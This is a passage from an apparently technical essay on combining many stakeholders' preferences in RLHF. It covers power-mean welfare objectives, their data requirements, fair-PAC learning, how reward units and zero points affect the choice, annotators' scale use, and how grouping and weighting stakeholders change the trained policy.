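|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50005 | 0.50020 | 0.00015 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2550 | 0.2601 | 0.0051 | 17 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 33 |
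| −1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 2 |
| −∞ | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 1 |

Inequality aversion alone doesn't make an objective sensitive to error, because the most inequality-averse objective in the table magnifies the error less than p = 0.5 does.

Cousins shows how the choice of objective affects the sample size needed. Suppose everyone in one group gets a reward of 1, and people in another get 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the Nash mean is √q. A developer who wants to be within 0.1 of it, and has seen only zeros from the second group, must report at most 0.1 in case q is 0. But if q is just above 0.04, the true Nash mean is above 0.2 and the report is wrong. Keeping the chance of this error below 5% takes at least 74 observations from the second group. By the same argument, the worst-off objective needs at least 14.

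The requirement grows very quickly when the second group has a small weight w. The Nash mean is then q^w, and for a tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the developer needs about

ln(1/δ) / (2ε)^(1/w)

observations. With the same tolerance and a weight of 10%, that is 29 million. The number is so large because the Nash mean is 0 if the group never gets a reward and 0.2 if it gets one about once in ten million tries. Few people would consider that difference important, so the example is as much an objection to using the Nash product near zero as it is a problem of data collection.

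For p from 1/2 up to 1, the error in the power mean can still shrink as 1/√m with m observations per group, even though the marginal weight grows without limit as a group's mean reward q approaches zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a group with q near zero also has a small variance, so the typical error in its estimated mean is at most about √(q/m). Near zero, the marginal weight is proportional to q^(p−1), and multiplying the two gives q^(p−1/2)/√m, which doesn't grow as q approaches zero. This argument doesn't apply to rewards fitted to comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary and errors are no smaller near it.

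The amount of data needed also depends on whether the objective keeps the outer exponent 1/p. Without it, the score at p = −1 is the negative of the average of 1/v_i. This ranks policies the same way, but in the table's example the same misreading would move the score from −5,000.5 to −1,250.5. Cousins prefers the power mean partly because it stays in the units of the original values, so a tolerance of 0.1 has a comparable meaning at every p.

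### Why malfare is easier to estimate

Malfare, the power mean of losses with p ≥ 1, doesn't have this problem. Its marginal weight is largest for groups with high losses, and for p > 1 a group's weight falls to zero as its loss approaches zero. Cousins proves that errors in the groups' losses never change malfare by more than the largest error. For p ≥ 1, the power mean of a sum is at most the sum of the power means, so adding errors to the losses raises malfare by at most the power mean of the errors, which can't exceed the largest error.

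If losses lie between 0 and r, and the developer has m examples from each of g groups, the error in a given model's malfare is at most

r · √(ln(2g/δ) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With five groups, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, 1,060 examples per group give an error of at most 0.05. With ten groups, it takes about 1,200 per group. The exponent p doesn't appear in the formula.

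The bound assumes m examples from every group, however small. A more inequality-averse objective needs more data from small groups. The marginal weight of a group's loss is at most w_i^(1/p), which for a group with 1% of the weight is 0.01 at p = 1, 0.1 at p = 2 and 0.63 at p = 10. If that group's loss is off by 0.08, malfare is off by at most 0.0008, 0.008 and 0.05, respectively. A developer who minimizes the average (p = 1) therefore needs little data from this group, but at p = 10 errors in its loss can matter nearly as much as errors in any other group's. Cousins gives this as the reason overfitting grew with p in the census experiment.

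### Fair-PAC learning

These bounds concern the malfare of one given model. Training also has to find a good model among many, some of which may look good on the training data by luck. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant defined in 1984, is a standard way to state when this is possible. A class of models is PAC-learnable if some algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class. The number of examples the algorithm needs may depend on ε, δ and the complexity of the class, but not on the distribution of the data.

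Cousins extends the definition to several groups. In fair-PAC learning, each of g groups has its own distribution, and the algorithm must return a model whose malfare is within ε of the lowest possible. The same algorithm must work for every p ≥ 1 and all group weights. The number of examples may also depend on g, but not on p or the weights. A developer can therefore decide how much data to collect before anyone agrees on p.

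An ordinary PAC learner is easiest to convert into a fair one when some model has zero loss for every group. The developer trains on an equal mixture of the groups until the average loss is at most ε/g, where g is the number of groups. No group's loss can then exceed ε, so malfare can't either, whatever the value of p. But the groups don't conflict in this case, and as Cousins acknowledges, the obvious solution is to satisfy everyone.

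Training an ordinary learner on a weighted mixture of the groups fails when the groups conflict. Suppose one group always wants answer a, another always wants b, and the objective is to minimize the larger loss. The best model gives each answer half the time, but the learner always gives the answer preferred by the group with more weight. If the weights are exactly equal, every mix of answers has the same average loss, so minimizing it doesn't favor the even split. So no fixed weighted average is enough to find the best model.

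The algorithm must therefore minimize malfare itself. This works if the class of models has uniform convergence, meaning that with enough examples, the measured losses of all the models are simultaneously close to their true losses. If every model's measured loss is within ε/2 of its true loss for every group, then every model's measured malfare is also within ε/2 of its true malfare. The model with the lowest measured malfare therefore has a true malfare within ε of the lowest in the class. The total number of examples is g times what one group needs for an accuracy of ε/2 with failure probability δ/g, and the same examples work for every p.

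When the task is to sort examples into finitely many categories, every PAC-learnable class of models has uniform convergence and is therefore also fair-PAC-learnable. For some other kinds of loss, Cousins leaves open whether every PAC-learnable class is also fair-PAC-learnable.

Having enough data doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the best model in reasonable time. Cousins proves that a computer can do so if the loss is convex in the model's parameters and some technical conditions hold, as with regularized logistic regression. Training a whole language model is not a convex problem, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

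Cousins also compares malfare with capping inequality and maximizing the average among models under the cap. Suppose three models have averages of 1, 2 and 3. The first has no inequality, the second is just under the cap, and the third is just over it. Choosing the second, which is the correct choice, requires measuring inequality precisely enough to tell that it is under the cap and the third is not. The amount of data this takes grows without limit as the models get closer to the cap. A floor on each stakeholder's reward has the same problem. A power mean avoids it because a small change in one group's loss never makes a model suddenly unacceptable.

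### A cautious algorithm for rewards learned from comparisons

Fair-PAC learning assumes the developer can observe losses. In RLHF, the developer has to infer each stakeholder's rewards from comparisons, and some responses may rarely appear in those comparisons. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by choosing the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data.

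The analysis assumes that a fixed language model describes each response with d known features, and that each stakeholder's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. As in SharedRep-RLHF, a shared matrix U reduces the features to r traits, and each stakeholder has separate weights on those traits. With 1,000 features, 5 traits and 100 stakeholders, there are 5,500 weights to learn, compared with 100,000 if each stakeholder had separate weights on all the features.

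The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit U and every stakeholder's trait weights together, using everyone's comparisons but keeping track of who made them.
2. For each stakeholder, build a confidence set of plausible reward functions. It contains those whose reward gaps on that stakeholder's comparisons differ from the fitted gaps by at most a set amount, in root mean square.
3. For each candidate policy, compute the lowest welfare that any combination of reward functions from these sets allows.
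4. Choose the policy for which this lowest welfare is highest.

For example, suppose one policy gives two stakeholders estimated values of (5, 5), each uncertain by 0.5, and a second gives them (6, 6), each uncertain by 3. The lowest plausible Nash means are 4.5 and 3, so the algorithm picks the first policy, even though its estimates are lower.

Using the lowest plausible values can also change who counts as worst-off. If stakeholder A's value is estimated at 4 ± 0.2 and B's at 5 ± 2, the lowest plausible values are 3.8 for A and 3 for B. The worst-off objective then favours B, who is probably better off than A but whose preferences are less well known.

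### The error bound

Zhong and colleagues measure the result by its shortfall, which is the welfare of the best policy minus that of the chosen one. They consider only policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. With K stakeholders who have each made n comparisons, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C* · √((r² + d r² log d / K + log(K/δ)) / n).

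The r² term accounts for the data needed to learn one stakeholder's trait weights. The term with d accounts for the data needed to learn the shared traits, and it shrinks as more stakeholders contribute data. The last term is needed for the guarantee to hold for all stakeholders at once.

The factor C* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses for the stakeholder with the poorest coverage. Suppose the best policy often cites sources, but only 1% of comparisons pair a response that cites sources with one that doesn't. If this feature determines C*, then C* is about ten times as large as it would be if every comparison did so, and the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

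Sharing traits improves the bound only when there are enough stakeholders. If each stakeholder had separate weights, the bound would have d, the number of features, in place of the expression in the inner brackets. With 1,000 features, 5 traits and δ = 0.05, that expression is about 17,300 for 10 stakeholders and 208 for 1,000 stakeholders. Ignoring constants, sharing therefore gives a better bound only above roughly 180 stakeholders. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, so it does not cover a person who has made 50 comparisons between responses with 1,000 features, however many other people contribute.

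### Why the three objectives share a rate

The same bound holds for the average, Nash and worst-off objectives, apart from the constant. Let W be the true welfare of a policy, and let Ŵ be its lowest plausible welfare. For the best policy π* and the chosen policy π̂, the shortfall is

W(π*) − W(π̂) = [W(π*) − Ŵ(π*)] + [Ŵ(π*) − Ŵ(π̂)] + [Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂)].

The algorithm chooses π̂ to maximize Ŵ, so Ŵ(π*) can't exceed Ŵ(π̂). If the true rewards are in the confidence sets, Ŵ(π̂) can't exceed W(π̂) either. The welfare lost by choosing π̂ instead of the best policy π* is then at most W(π*) − Ŵ(π*). This bound depends on how accurately the data determine the stakeholders' values under π*, and errors in estimating their values under other policies don't increase it.

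These errors in individual values limit the error in welfare. For the average, the welfare error is at most the average of the individual errors, and for the worst-off objective it is at most the largest individual error. For the Nash objective, Zhong and colleagues prove that if all values lie between a floor and a ceiling, the welfare error is at most the average individual error times the ratio of the ceiling to the floor.

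The constant in each reward keeps the reward above a positive minimum. If the fitted part of the reward lies between −1 and 1, adding 1.1 gives values between 0.1 and 2.1, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is 21. Adding 2 gives values between 1 and 3 and reduces the ratio to 3. This makes the bound on the shortfall seven times smaller, a reduction that would otherwise take 49 times as much data. But the larger constant also brings the Nash objective closer to the average, so part of the saving comes from changing the goal. Without a positive minimum, the ratio has no upper limit and the proof for the Nash objective fails.

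Zhong and colleagues don't analyse finite negative values of p, but the same argument works for these values with the largest individual error multiplied by w^(1/p), where w is the smallest stakeholder weight. With 100 equally weighted stakeholders, the multiplier is at most 100 at p = −1 and about 2.5 at p = −5. In the worst case, moderate inequality aversion can therefore require more data than considering only the worst-off stakeholder.

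### What an equal rate leaves out

Keeping the shortfall small protects individual stakeholders more under some objectives than others. With 100 stakeholders, an average that is 0.01 too low could mean that one person has lost a whole unit of reward. If the Nash mean is 1% below its maximum, one person's value could be 2.7 times as high with no loss to anyone else, since 1.01^100 is about 2.7. Zhong and colleagues' guarantee against such missed improvements weakens in proportion to the number of stakeholders. If the lowest value is within 0.01 of the highest attainable minimum, every stakeholder gets at least that minimum less 0.01.

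The comparison also changes when some stakeholders supply less data. In this case, Zhong and colleagues set n to the smallest number of comparisons from any stakeholder, which gives a bound that is valid but too pessimistic for the average. Suppose errors shrink as 1/√n, and 99 stakeholders have each made 10,000 comparisons and have errors of 0.01, while one has made 100 and has an error of 0.1. The average is then off by at most 0.011, but the lowest value could be off by 0.1.

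The best way to divide a fixed number of comparisons among stakeholders therefore depends on p. For the average, a developer should collect comparisons roughly in proportion to the stakeholders' weights. For the worst-off objective, equal numbers are a better default, since any stakeholder could turn out to be worst off. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons to divide between a majority and a group that makes up 1% of the population. Switching from proportional to equal numbers gives the small group 5,000 comparisons instead of 100. Its error falls by a factor of seven, while the majority's rises by about 40%.

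Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times C* · √(r/n). When there are many stakeholders, their upper bound is larger than this by a factor of about √r, so it might overstate the necessary data by a factor of r. The lower bound doesn't show how disagreement among stakeholders affects the amount of data needed, because its proof uses stakeholders with identical rewards and identical data, for whom every power mean has the same value.

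The simulation doesn't compare the objectives' data needs either. It had 24 stakeholders in three clusters, 24 features and 3 traits. The stakeholders with the least data made between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each. The cautious algorithm, trained for the Nash objective, had a lower shortfall than separate or pooled reward models at every sample size. The pooled models stopped improving well short of the best policy, while the separate models kept improving. None of these baselines used confidence sets, so the shortfalls alone don't show how much of the advantage came from sharing traits and how much from caution.

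### When each person has made few comparisons

Individual annotators rarely supply as much data as these bounds require. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), Park, Liu and colleagues also fit a shared representation and individual weights together, but their representation can be any function in a chosen class, such as a neural network, rather than only a matrix. They then combine the individual rewards with a family of rules derived from six axioms, and prove sample bounds for the resulting policy.

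Park and colleagues describe their bounds as near-optimal. An upper bound is near-optimal when it is close to a lower bound that no method can beat on the hardest problems of the same kind. A developer can't learn from such a bound how many comparisons a particular set of people must make.

If each person has made too few comparisons to learn an individual reward function, Park and colleagues suggest clustering people and learning one reward function per cluster. A cluster of 200 people who have made 50 comparisons each has 10,000 in total, which reduces random error by a factor of about 14 compared with one person's data. But the method ignores differences within the cluster, which causes an error that more data doesn't remove. The worst-off objective then protects the worst-off cluster, where some people may be much worse off than the cluster's reward shows.

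Park and colleagues also consider asking people for probabilities instead of choices. Someone might report, for example, a 73% chance of preferring one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that one report implies a reward gap of about 1. Estimating the same gap with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 500 independent choices. The saving is smaller if people can't state their probabilities accurately.

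### What annotation data usually lack

Zhong and colleagues assume that the data record which stakeholder made each comparison, but several prominent preference datasets lack this information. Algorithms such as MaxMin-RLHF can infer groups from people's choices, but putting someone in the wrong group distorts the reward functions of both that group and the correct one. The error bound doesn't cover such mistakes, and Zhong and colleagues list uncertainty about group membership as an open problem.

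The theory also requires the compared responses to differ in every direction of the feature space, for every stakeholder. Real data may not meet this requirement, because responses sampled from a single model often resemble each other and developers may send different prompts to different groups. If one group has only compared answers about cooking, developers can learn little from its choices about what it wants from medical advice. Collecting more cooking comparisons doesn't help, because the group still hasn't compared any medical answers.

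The error bound also assumes that stakeholders' preferences vary to a similar degree in each of the r shared traits. This assumption fails if, for example, one stakeholder in 1,000 uses a screen reader and cares how well responses work with it, while nobody else does. The other 999 stakeholders' comparisons then contain almost no information about this trait. So the bound doesn't cover a small minority that wants something nobody else wants, which is one of the cases where the choice of p matters most.

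Finally, each stakeholder must have a reward function that explains their choices. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits. For such preferences, Zhong and colleagues' second algorithm averages the stakeholders' win margins for each pair of responses and looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average. This algorithm has no p to choose because a power mean needs rewards to combine.

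## Which units and zero points the rewards are measured in

The result of a power mean depends on the scale of the rewards it combines. The table shows which of the policies X (9, 9, 1), Y (6, 6, 3) and Z (4, 4, 4) scores highest after different changes to these rewards. None of the changes affects how any stakeholder ranks the policies.

| Change to the rewards | Average | Nash | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
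| None | X | Y | Z |
| Multiply C's by 10 | Z | Y | X |
| Multiply everyone's by 10 | X | Y | Z |
| Add 10 to everyone's | X | X | Z |
| Add 10 to C's only | X | X | X |

Multiplying C's rewards by ten changes the policy with the highest average from C's least preferred to C's favourite. The worst-off objective undergoes the reverse change, because C now appears to be the best off under every policy. In general, multiplying stakeholder i's rewards by c turns the term w_i v_i^p into w_i c^p v_i^p, which is the same as multiplying the weight w_i by c^p. With c = 10, C's effective weight grows tenfold at p = 1 and about threefold at p = 0.5, stays the same at p = 0, and shrinks to a tenth at p = −1.

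Changing the units of the rewards doesn't affect how the Nash objective (p = 0) ranks policies, but changing the zero point can. Under policy X, one more unit for C is worth nine more for A at p = 0. If everyone's rewards were 10 higher, it would be worth only 19/11, or about 1.7, which is the exchange rate p = 0.75 gives on the original scale. So we can tell little about a developer's attitude to inequality from their choice of p = 0 unless we also know where zero is.

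### What comparisons reveal

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each person's rewards, so it can differ from person to person. It could also differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare responses to the same prompt.

Zhong and colleagues fix the zero point by assumption, adding the same constant C_0 to every stakeholder's weighted sum of features. As they acknowledge, a different constant may select a different policy, so their guarantees hold only for the constant they chose. Using the same constant for every stakeholder is also a strong assumption, because it implies that a response whose features were all zero would be worth C_0 to each of them, and no comparison can confirm this.

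The unit is set by choice probabilities, so a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response. This chance depends on how consistently a person answers as well as on how much they care. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to assume that people add random noise to each reward before comparing them. A fitted reward then measures a person's preferences in multiples of their own noise.

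*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this property to simulate noisy labellers. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every reward difference, so a labeller who judged a pair correctly 90% of the time would then do so 75% of the time. A developer who sees only the comparisons can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones.

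Suppose two people care equally about the length of an answer but want opposite things. One reads attentively and picks the short answer 95% of the time. The other clicks through quickly and picks the long answer 73% of the time. Their fitted reward gaps are 2.9 and 1, so the average of the fitted rewards favours the short answer by almost 1, although the true preferences cancel out. If the first person always picked the short answer, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and only regularization or a cap on rewards would keep it finite. At p = 1, a decisive annotator therefore has more influence than a hesitant one, even if no more is at stake for them. (People can also exaggerate on purpose.)

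Differences in scale between people change the objective, but a factor common to everyone causes no such problem, provided that the developer multiplies the drift penalty by the same factor. For linear rewards, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) therefore aims to recover the population's average reward only up to a positive factor.

### Respecting rescaling or respecting shifts

Power means rank policies the same way when all rewards grow by a common factor, but not when they all grow by a common constant. Park and colleagues use a family with the opposite property. It combines the rewards r_1, …, r_N into

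(1/α) · log((exp(α r_1) + … + exp(α r_N))/N).

The result approaches the average reward as α goes to 0 and the lowest reward as α goes to minus infinity. It corresponds to the tilted loss from federated learning, applied to rewards, with t = −α.

Adding 10 to everyone's rewards adds 10 to the result, so the ranking doesn't change. The rule also works with negative rewards. But multiplying everyone's rewards by c has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying α by c. At α = −0.1, the rule selects policy X. It selects Y if all the rewards are 5 times as large, and Z if they are 20 times as large. The right α therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, as the right t does for losses.

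For a single response, the exponential rule is the logarithm of a power mean of exp(r_1), …, exp(r_N), with p = α. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of preferring y to y′ are the ratio of these exponentials, exp(r(y))/exp(r(y′)). Ranking responses by the average of r is the same as ranking them by the Nash product of exp(r), so whether someone calls this rule utilitarian or Nash depends on whether they call r or exp(r) the reward.

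Comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined in each person's rewards, and a rule that respects common shifts doesn't solve this problem. Adding b to one person's rewards multiplies that person's weight in the exponential rule by exp(αb). With α = −0.5 and b = 10, the weight falls by more than 99%. Park and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the reference policy's reward, but only after combining the individual rewards, so each person's constant still affects the result.

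### Which objectives survive which assumptions

Social choice theorists approach this question by requiring a rule to rank policies the same way for any two sets of rewards that the evidence can't distinguish. Drawing on results by the economist Kevin Roberts, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) list the power means that meet this requirement under different assumptions in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* The first five rows of the table follow their list but omit the power mean that equals the best-off stakeholder's reward. The last row adds a case they don't include.

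| Changes the evidence can't detect | What people's rewards have in common | Power means that survive |
|---|---|---|
| A different factor and constant for each person | Nothing | None |
| A common factor, but a different constant for each person | Units | Average |
| Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Levels | Worst-off |
| A common factor and a common constant | Units and levels | Average, worst-off |
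| A common factor only | Units, levels and zero point | All |
| A different factor for each person, but no constants | Zero point | Nash |

The last row follows from the factor c^p, which equals 1 for every c only at p = 0. The table covers only power means, but other objectives also remain valid when units and levels are comparable, such as those that weight people by their rank from worst-off to best-off.

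Rewards fitted to comparisons belong in the first row, or in the second if the developer assumes everyone's answers are equally noisy. Comparisons alone therefore support at most the average, which agrees with Shirali and colleagues' theorem about weighted sums. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, prove a related result for sequential decisions, that if only units are comparable, three standard conditions lead to an essentially utilitarian reward. Two of these conditions are that unanimous preferences prevail and that everyone counts equally.

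None of this makes the average fairer than the other objectives. Even someone who uses the average needs a reason to believe that one person's unit of reward equals another's.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, examine where a common unit could come from. They call people's utilities comparable if some change in the outcome always raises everyone's utility by the same amount. For example, suppose giving everyone an extra hour of free time always raised each person's utility by 1, whatever else they had. A difference of 1 would then mean the same for all of them, because the hour would serve as an outside standard, as a metre rule does for lengths.

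For people who maximize expected utility, Caradonna and Raines show that three familiar rules add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit: Harsanyi's sum, the sum after rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range, and the Nash product, whose logarithm is a sum. If people's preferences vary enough, every rule of this kind is one of these three or a simple combination of them. On this view, choosing between p = 1 and p = 0 means choosing a unit rather than a degree of inequality aversion, and p = −1 appears to have no similar justification. They leave the choice among valid units to further economic or ethical argument.

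### Putting everyone on a common scale

The most direct fix is to rescale each person's rewards from 0 to 1. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, assign 0 to each person's worst policy and 1 to their best. If X, Y and Z are the only policies, the rewards for X become (1, 1, 0), those for Y become (0.4, 0.4, 0.67) and those for Z become (0, 0, 1). X still has the highest average, while Y is best under both the Nash and worst-off objectives. Multiplying C's original rewards by 10, or adding 10 to them, no longer makes a difference.

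But the outcome now depends on which extreme options are available. Suppose training could also produce a fourth policy with original rewards of (0, 0, 24). The rescaled rewards become (0.67, 0.67, 0.09) for Y and (0.44, 0.44, 0.13) for Z, so the worst-off objective selects Z instead of Y, even though none of the three objectives selects the new policy. With a language model, finding each stakeholder's best and worst policy would take separate training runs, and the worst policies would probably produce gibberish or abuse that no developer would release.

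Giving everyone's rewards the same range also treats everyone's stakes as equal. If one person's best and worst policies differ only in formatting, and another's differ in whether the medical advice is safe, both differences count as 1. This is a reasonable default when a developer knows nothing about how much people care, but it discards any such information the developer does have.

Even people who agree to normalize can disagree about how. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies the allocation of donor hearts, represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features. It scales each list so that the squared weights sum to 1, then averages the lists. The paper acknowledges that this requires a common normalization and mentions an alternative in which the weights sum to 1. With the first method, someone who cares equally about four features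 has a weight of 0.5 on each and 2 in total, while someone who cares about only one has a total of 1. The alternative gives both a total of 1, so the first method favours people with broad concerns by comparison.

Another option is to measure gains over the reference policy. A gain is a difference between two rewards, so the unknown constant cancels and comparisons can identify the gain up to the person's unit. This is enough for the Nash objective, which then uses the reference policy as its disagreement point. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists Nash's bargaining solution as unaffected by changes to either party's unit or zero point, unlike the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives.

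The unit is still a problem for the other two objectives. Counting gains also makes the worst-off objective favour whoever gains least, rather than whoever has least. With the earlier reference policy of (3, 3, 0), it selects Y instead of Z, because the smallest gain is 3 under Y and 1 under Z.

Developers can avoid fitted rewards by using win rates. Each stakeholder's value is the chance that they prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and 50% means the person prefers each policy's response equally often, so any power mean can combine them. But win rates still depend on how consistently people answer, and they compress differences between strong preferences. Doubling a reward gap from 3 to 6 raises the win rate only from 95% to 99.8%, so a large benefit to someone who already prefers the new policy hardly counts.

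Alamdari and colleagues remove the dependence on noise by ranking policies directly. A person's score for a policy is the fraction of all possible policies that give that person a lower expected reward. They represent policies by their occupancies, which form a many-sided solid, and compute volumes within it to measure this fraction. Adding up everyone's scores for each policy gives a version of Borda count. Changing one person's unit or zero point has no effect, because it doesn't change that person's ranking of the policies.

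Like other versions of Borda count, this method ignores how strongly people prefer one policy to another, and its scores depend on which policies are possible, including those nobody would want. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that several of their voting rules are computationally hard to apply. They use mixed integer linear programming to find solutions, which is plausible for small decision problems but hardly plausible for the space of everything a language model could write.

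### Different preferences or different use of the scale

Asking people for ratings instead of choices does not avoid the problem, because people use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators compress a 0–100 scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. A model fitted to everyone's ratings together mixes these habits with real differences in how people judge responses.

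A study of demographic differences shows how hard the two are to separate. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five language-model responses to gender-related prompts. Participants rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total.

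Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. (The abstract gives 27.9%, which the results section reports for sensitivity.) Given the statistical model, these percentages probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than differences in points on the scale.

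Ali and colleagues conclude that demographic groups differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality. That may be right, but the ratings are equally consistent with men and women perceiving the same toxicity and men needing more of it before they choose "agree". The statistical model gives each participant a baseline, but it doesn't account for people using a wider or narrower range of the scale, and it attributes any average difference between groups to demographics. It therefore can't show whether the groups differ in their judgments or in how they express them.

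More ratings of the same kind wouldn't settle this. If men and women ranked the same responses in different orders, that would be evidence of different judgments, since stretching or shifting a scale can't reverse an order. But a uniform gap could come from either different judgments or different uses of the scale. To tell which, a developer would need an outside standard, such as how much longer people would wait to avoid a toxic answer, and would have to assume that everyone dislikes waiting equally.

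The differences matter for training whichever explanation is correct. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models separately on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic responses than models trained on men's, according to an automatic judge. If women really are more concerned about toxicity, rescaling the two groups' ratings to have the same average removes that difference from the data. If the groups only use the scale differently, leaving the ratings as they are lets that difference in scale use influence the model.

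One compromise is to correct each person's scale only partly. *PEBS* recommends partial pooling, which pulls each rater's estimates towards those of the whole group. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, adds an offset and a slope for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. It keeps the slopes between 0.5 and 2, so the correction can change one annotator's scale relative to another's by at most a factor of four. The stated aim is to remove some noise while keeping most of the differences between annotators' preferences. Whoever sets the limits must still judge how much of a difference counts as noise.

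Correcting for consistency raises the same difficulty. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who answered less consistently were systematically more permissive about harmful content. In simulations that drew five annotators for each prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Scaling up the less consistent annotators' fitted rewards to offset their noise would therefore also make the average more tolerant of harmful responses.

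## Who counts as a stakeholder, and with what weight

Even when everyone's rewards are on a common scale, a developer has to decide whose rewards enter the power mean and how much each one counts. These decisions are separate from the choice of p. Two developers who both choose the Nash objective can train very different policies if one treats a hundred people as a hundred stakeholders and the other sorts them into two groups. Much of the theory takes these decisions as given. Zhong and colleagues, for example, treat the parties and their weights as "externally specified".

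### Counting people, groups or comparisons

Suppose 90 people prefer response A and 10 prefer B, and everyone gets 1 from the response they prefer and 0 from the other. As in the 70/30 example, a model trained on the Nash objective gives each response in proportion to the total weight of the stakeholders who prefer it.

If every person has equal weight, the policy answers A 90% of the time. If the two camps are the stakeholders and have equal weight, it answers A 50% of the time. If the developer then splits the smaller camp into two groups of five, perhaps by age, and gives the three groups equal weight, the policy answers A 33% of the time, although all ten people still want B. If the developer instead merges all hundred people into one stakeholder whose reward is their average, the policy always answers A, because the power mean of a single value is that value at any p.

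Developers who never choose weights usually weight people by how much data they supply. Pooled RLHF adds up the loss over all comparisons, so someone who made 200 comparisons counts ten times as much as someone who made 20. If 90% of people prefer A to B, but each of B's supporters makes ten times as many comparisons as each of A's, B wins 1,000 of every 1,900 comparisons and the pooled reward model ranks B first. The number of comparisons people make may depend on their free time or on how many tasks they received, and neither is a good reason to give their preferences more weight.

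### Weights matter less as p falls

For other values of p, the formula from the 70/30 example still applies, with the camps' total weights in place of their population shares. The table shows how often the policy answers A.

| p | Equal weight per person | Two groups, equal weights | Three groups, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | any mix | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 50% | 20% |
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 33% |
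| −1 | 75% | 50% | 41% |
| −5 | 59% | 50% | 47% |
| −∞ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As p goes to minus infinity, the formula's exponent, 1/(1 − p), goes to zero and the weights lose all effect. The worst-off objective still depends on how the developer draws the groups. Splitting B's supporters doesn't change it, because both halves have the same reward, but splitting a group whose members fare differently can, because one of the new groups may be worse off than any of the original groups.

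By contrast, the average doesn't depend on how the developer groups people, provided each group's weight is its share of the population. The weighted average of the group averages is then the average over all people.

Cousins acknowledges that weights may seem unfair, but defends them as a way to represent population sizes. Suppose a group with weight w and value v splits into two groups with the same value, whose weights w′ and w″ sum to w. Since w v^p = w′ v^p + w″ v^p, the power mean stays the same at every p. If every group instead gets equal weight, a split can change the power mean except in the worst-off limit, so an arbitrary decision to split a group can change the policy.

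### Inequality inside a group

A group's reward is normally the average of its members' rewards, which can hide large differences between them. Lowering p doesn't correct for these differences, because the power mean is applied only to the group averages. Suppose there are two groups, one of 90 people and one of ten. The first policy gives 6 to everyone in the larger group, 8 to eight people in the smaller group, and 0 to the other two. The second policy gives everyone 5. The group averages are (6, 6.4) under the first policy and (5, 5) under the second, so every power mean selects the first, whatever the weights. If the stakeholders are individuals instead, the Nash and worst-off objectives both select the second policy, because two people get 0 under the first.

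Individual annotators rarely make enough comparisons to train a separate reward function for each of them, so some grouping is often unavoidable. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual approaches are to group annotators by demographic category or by the preferences their choices reveal.

If stakeholders are defined by demographic category, people can check whether a developer included theirs, but members of the same category may want opposite things. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, the group's average reward is the same for short and long answers, so the objective doesn't reflect their disagreement.

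Clustering people by preference produces groups whose members agree more, but the developer usually has to choose the number of clusters, as in MaxMin-RLHF. If groups are weighted equally, this choice can change the result as much as going from two groups to three did in the example. People may also never learn which cluster they are in.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that avoids clusters. It fits a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the population's win rates. But different populations can produce the same win rates, so the fitted functions may not correspond to real groups.

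### Inferring group shares without labels

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim and colleagues ask how much anonymous comparisons can reveal about group sizes. They assign people to groups by their favourite response and give an example with two populations:

- In the first, a third of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, a third in the order 2, 1, 3, and a third in the order 3, 1, 2.
- In the second, two thirds rank them in the order 1, 2, 3, and one third in the order 3, 2, 1.

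In both populations, response 1 beats each of the others in two thirds of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 in two thirds, so no amount of anonymous data can distinguish them. Suppose people get a reward of 1 from their first choice, 1/2 from their second and 0 from their third. In the first population, always giving response 1 maximizes the worst-off group's reward, at 1/2. In the second, always giving response 1 gives a third of people 0, while always giving response 2 would give everyone 1/2.

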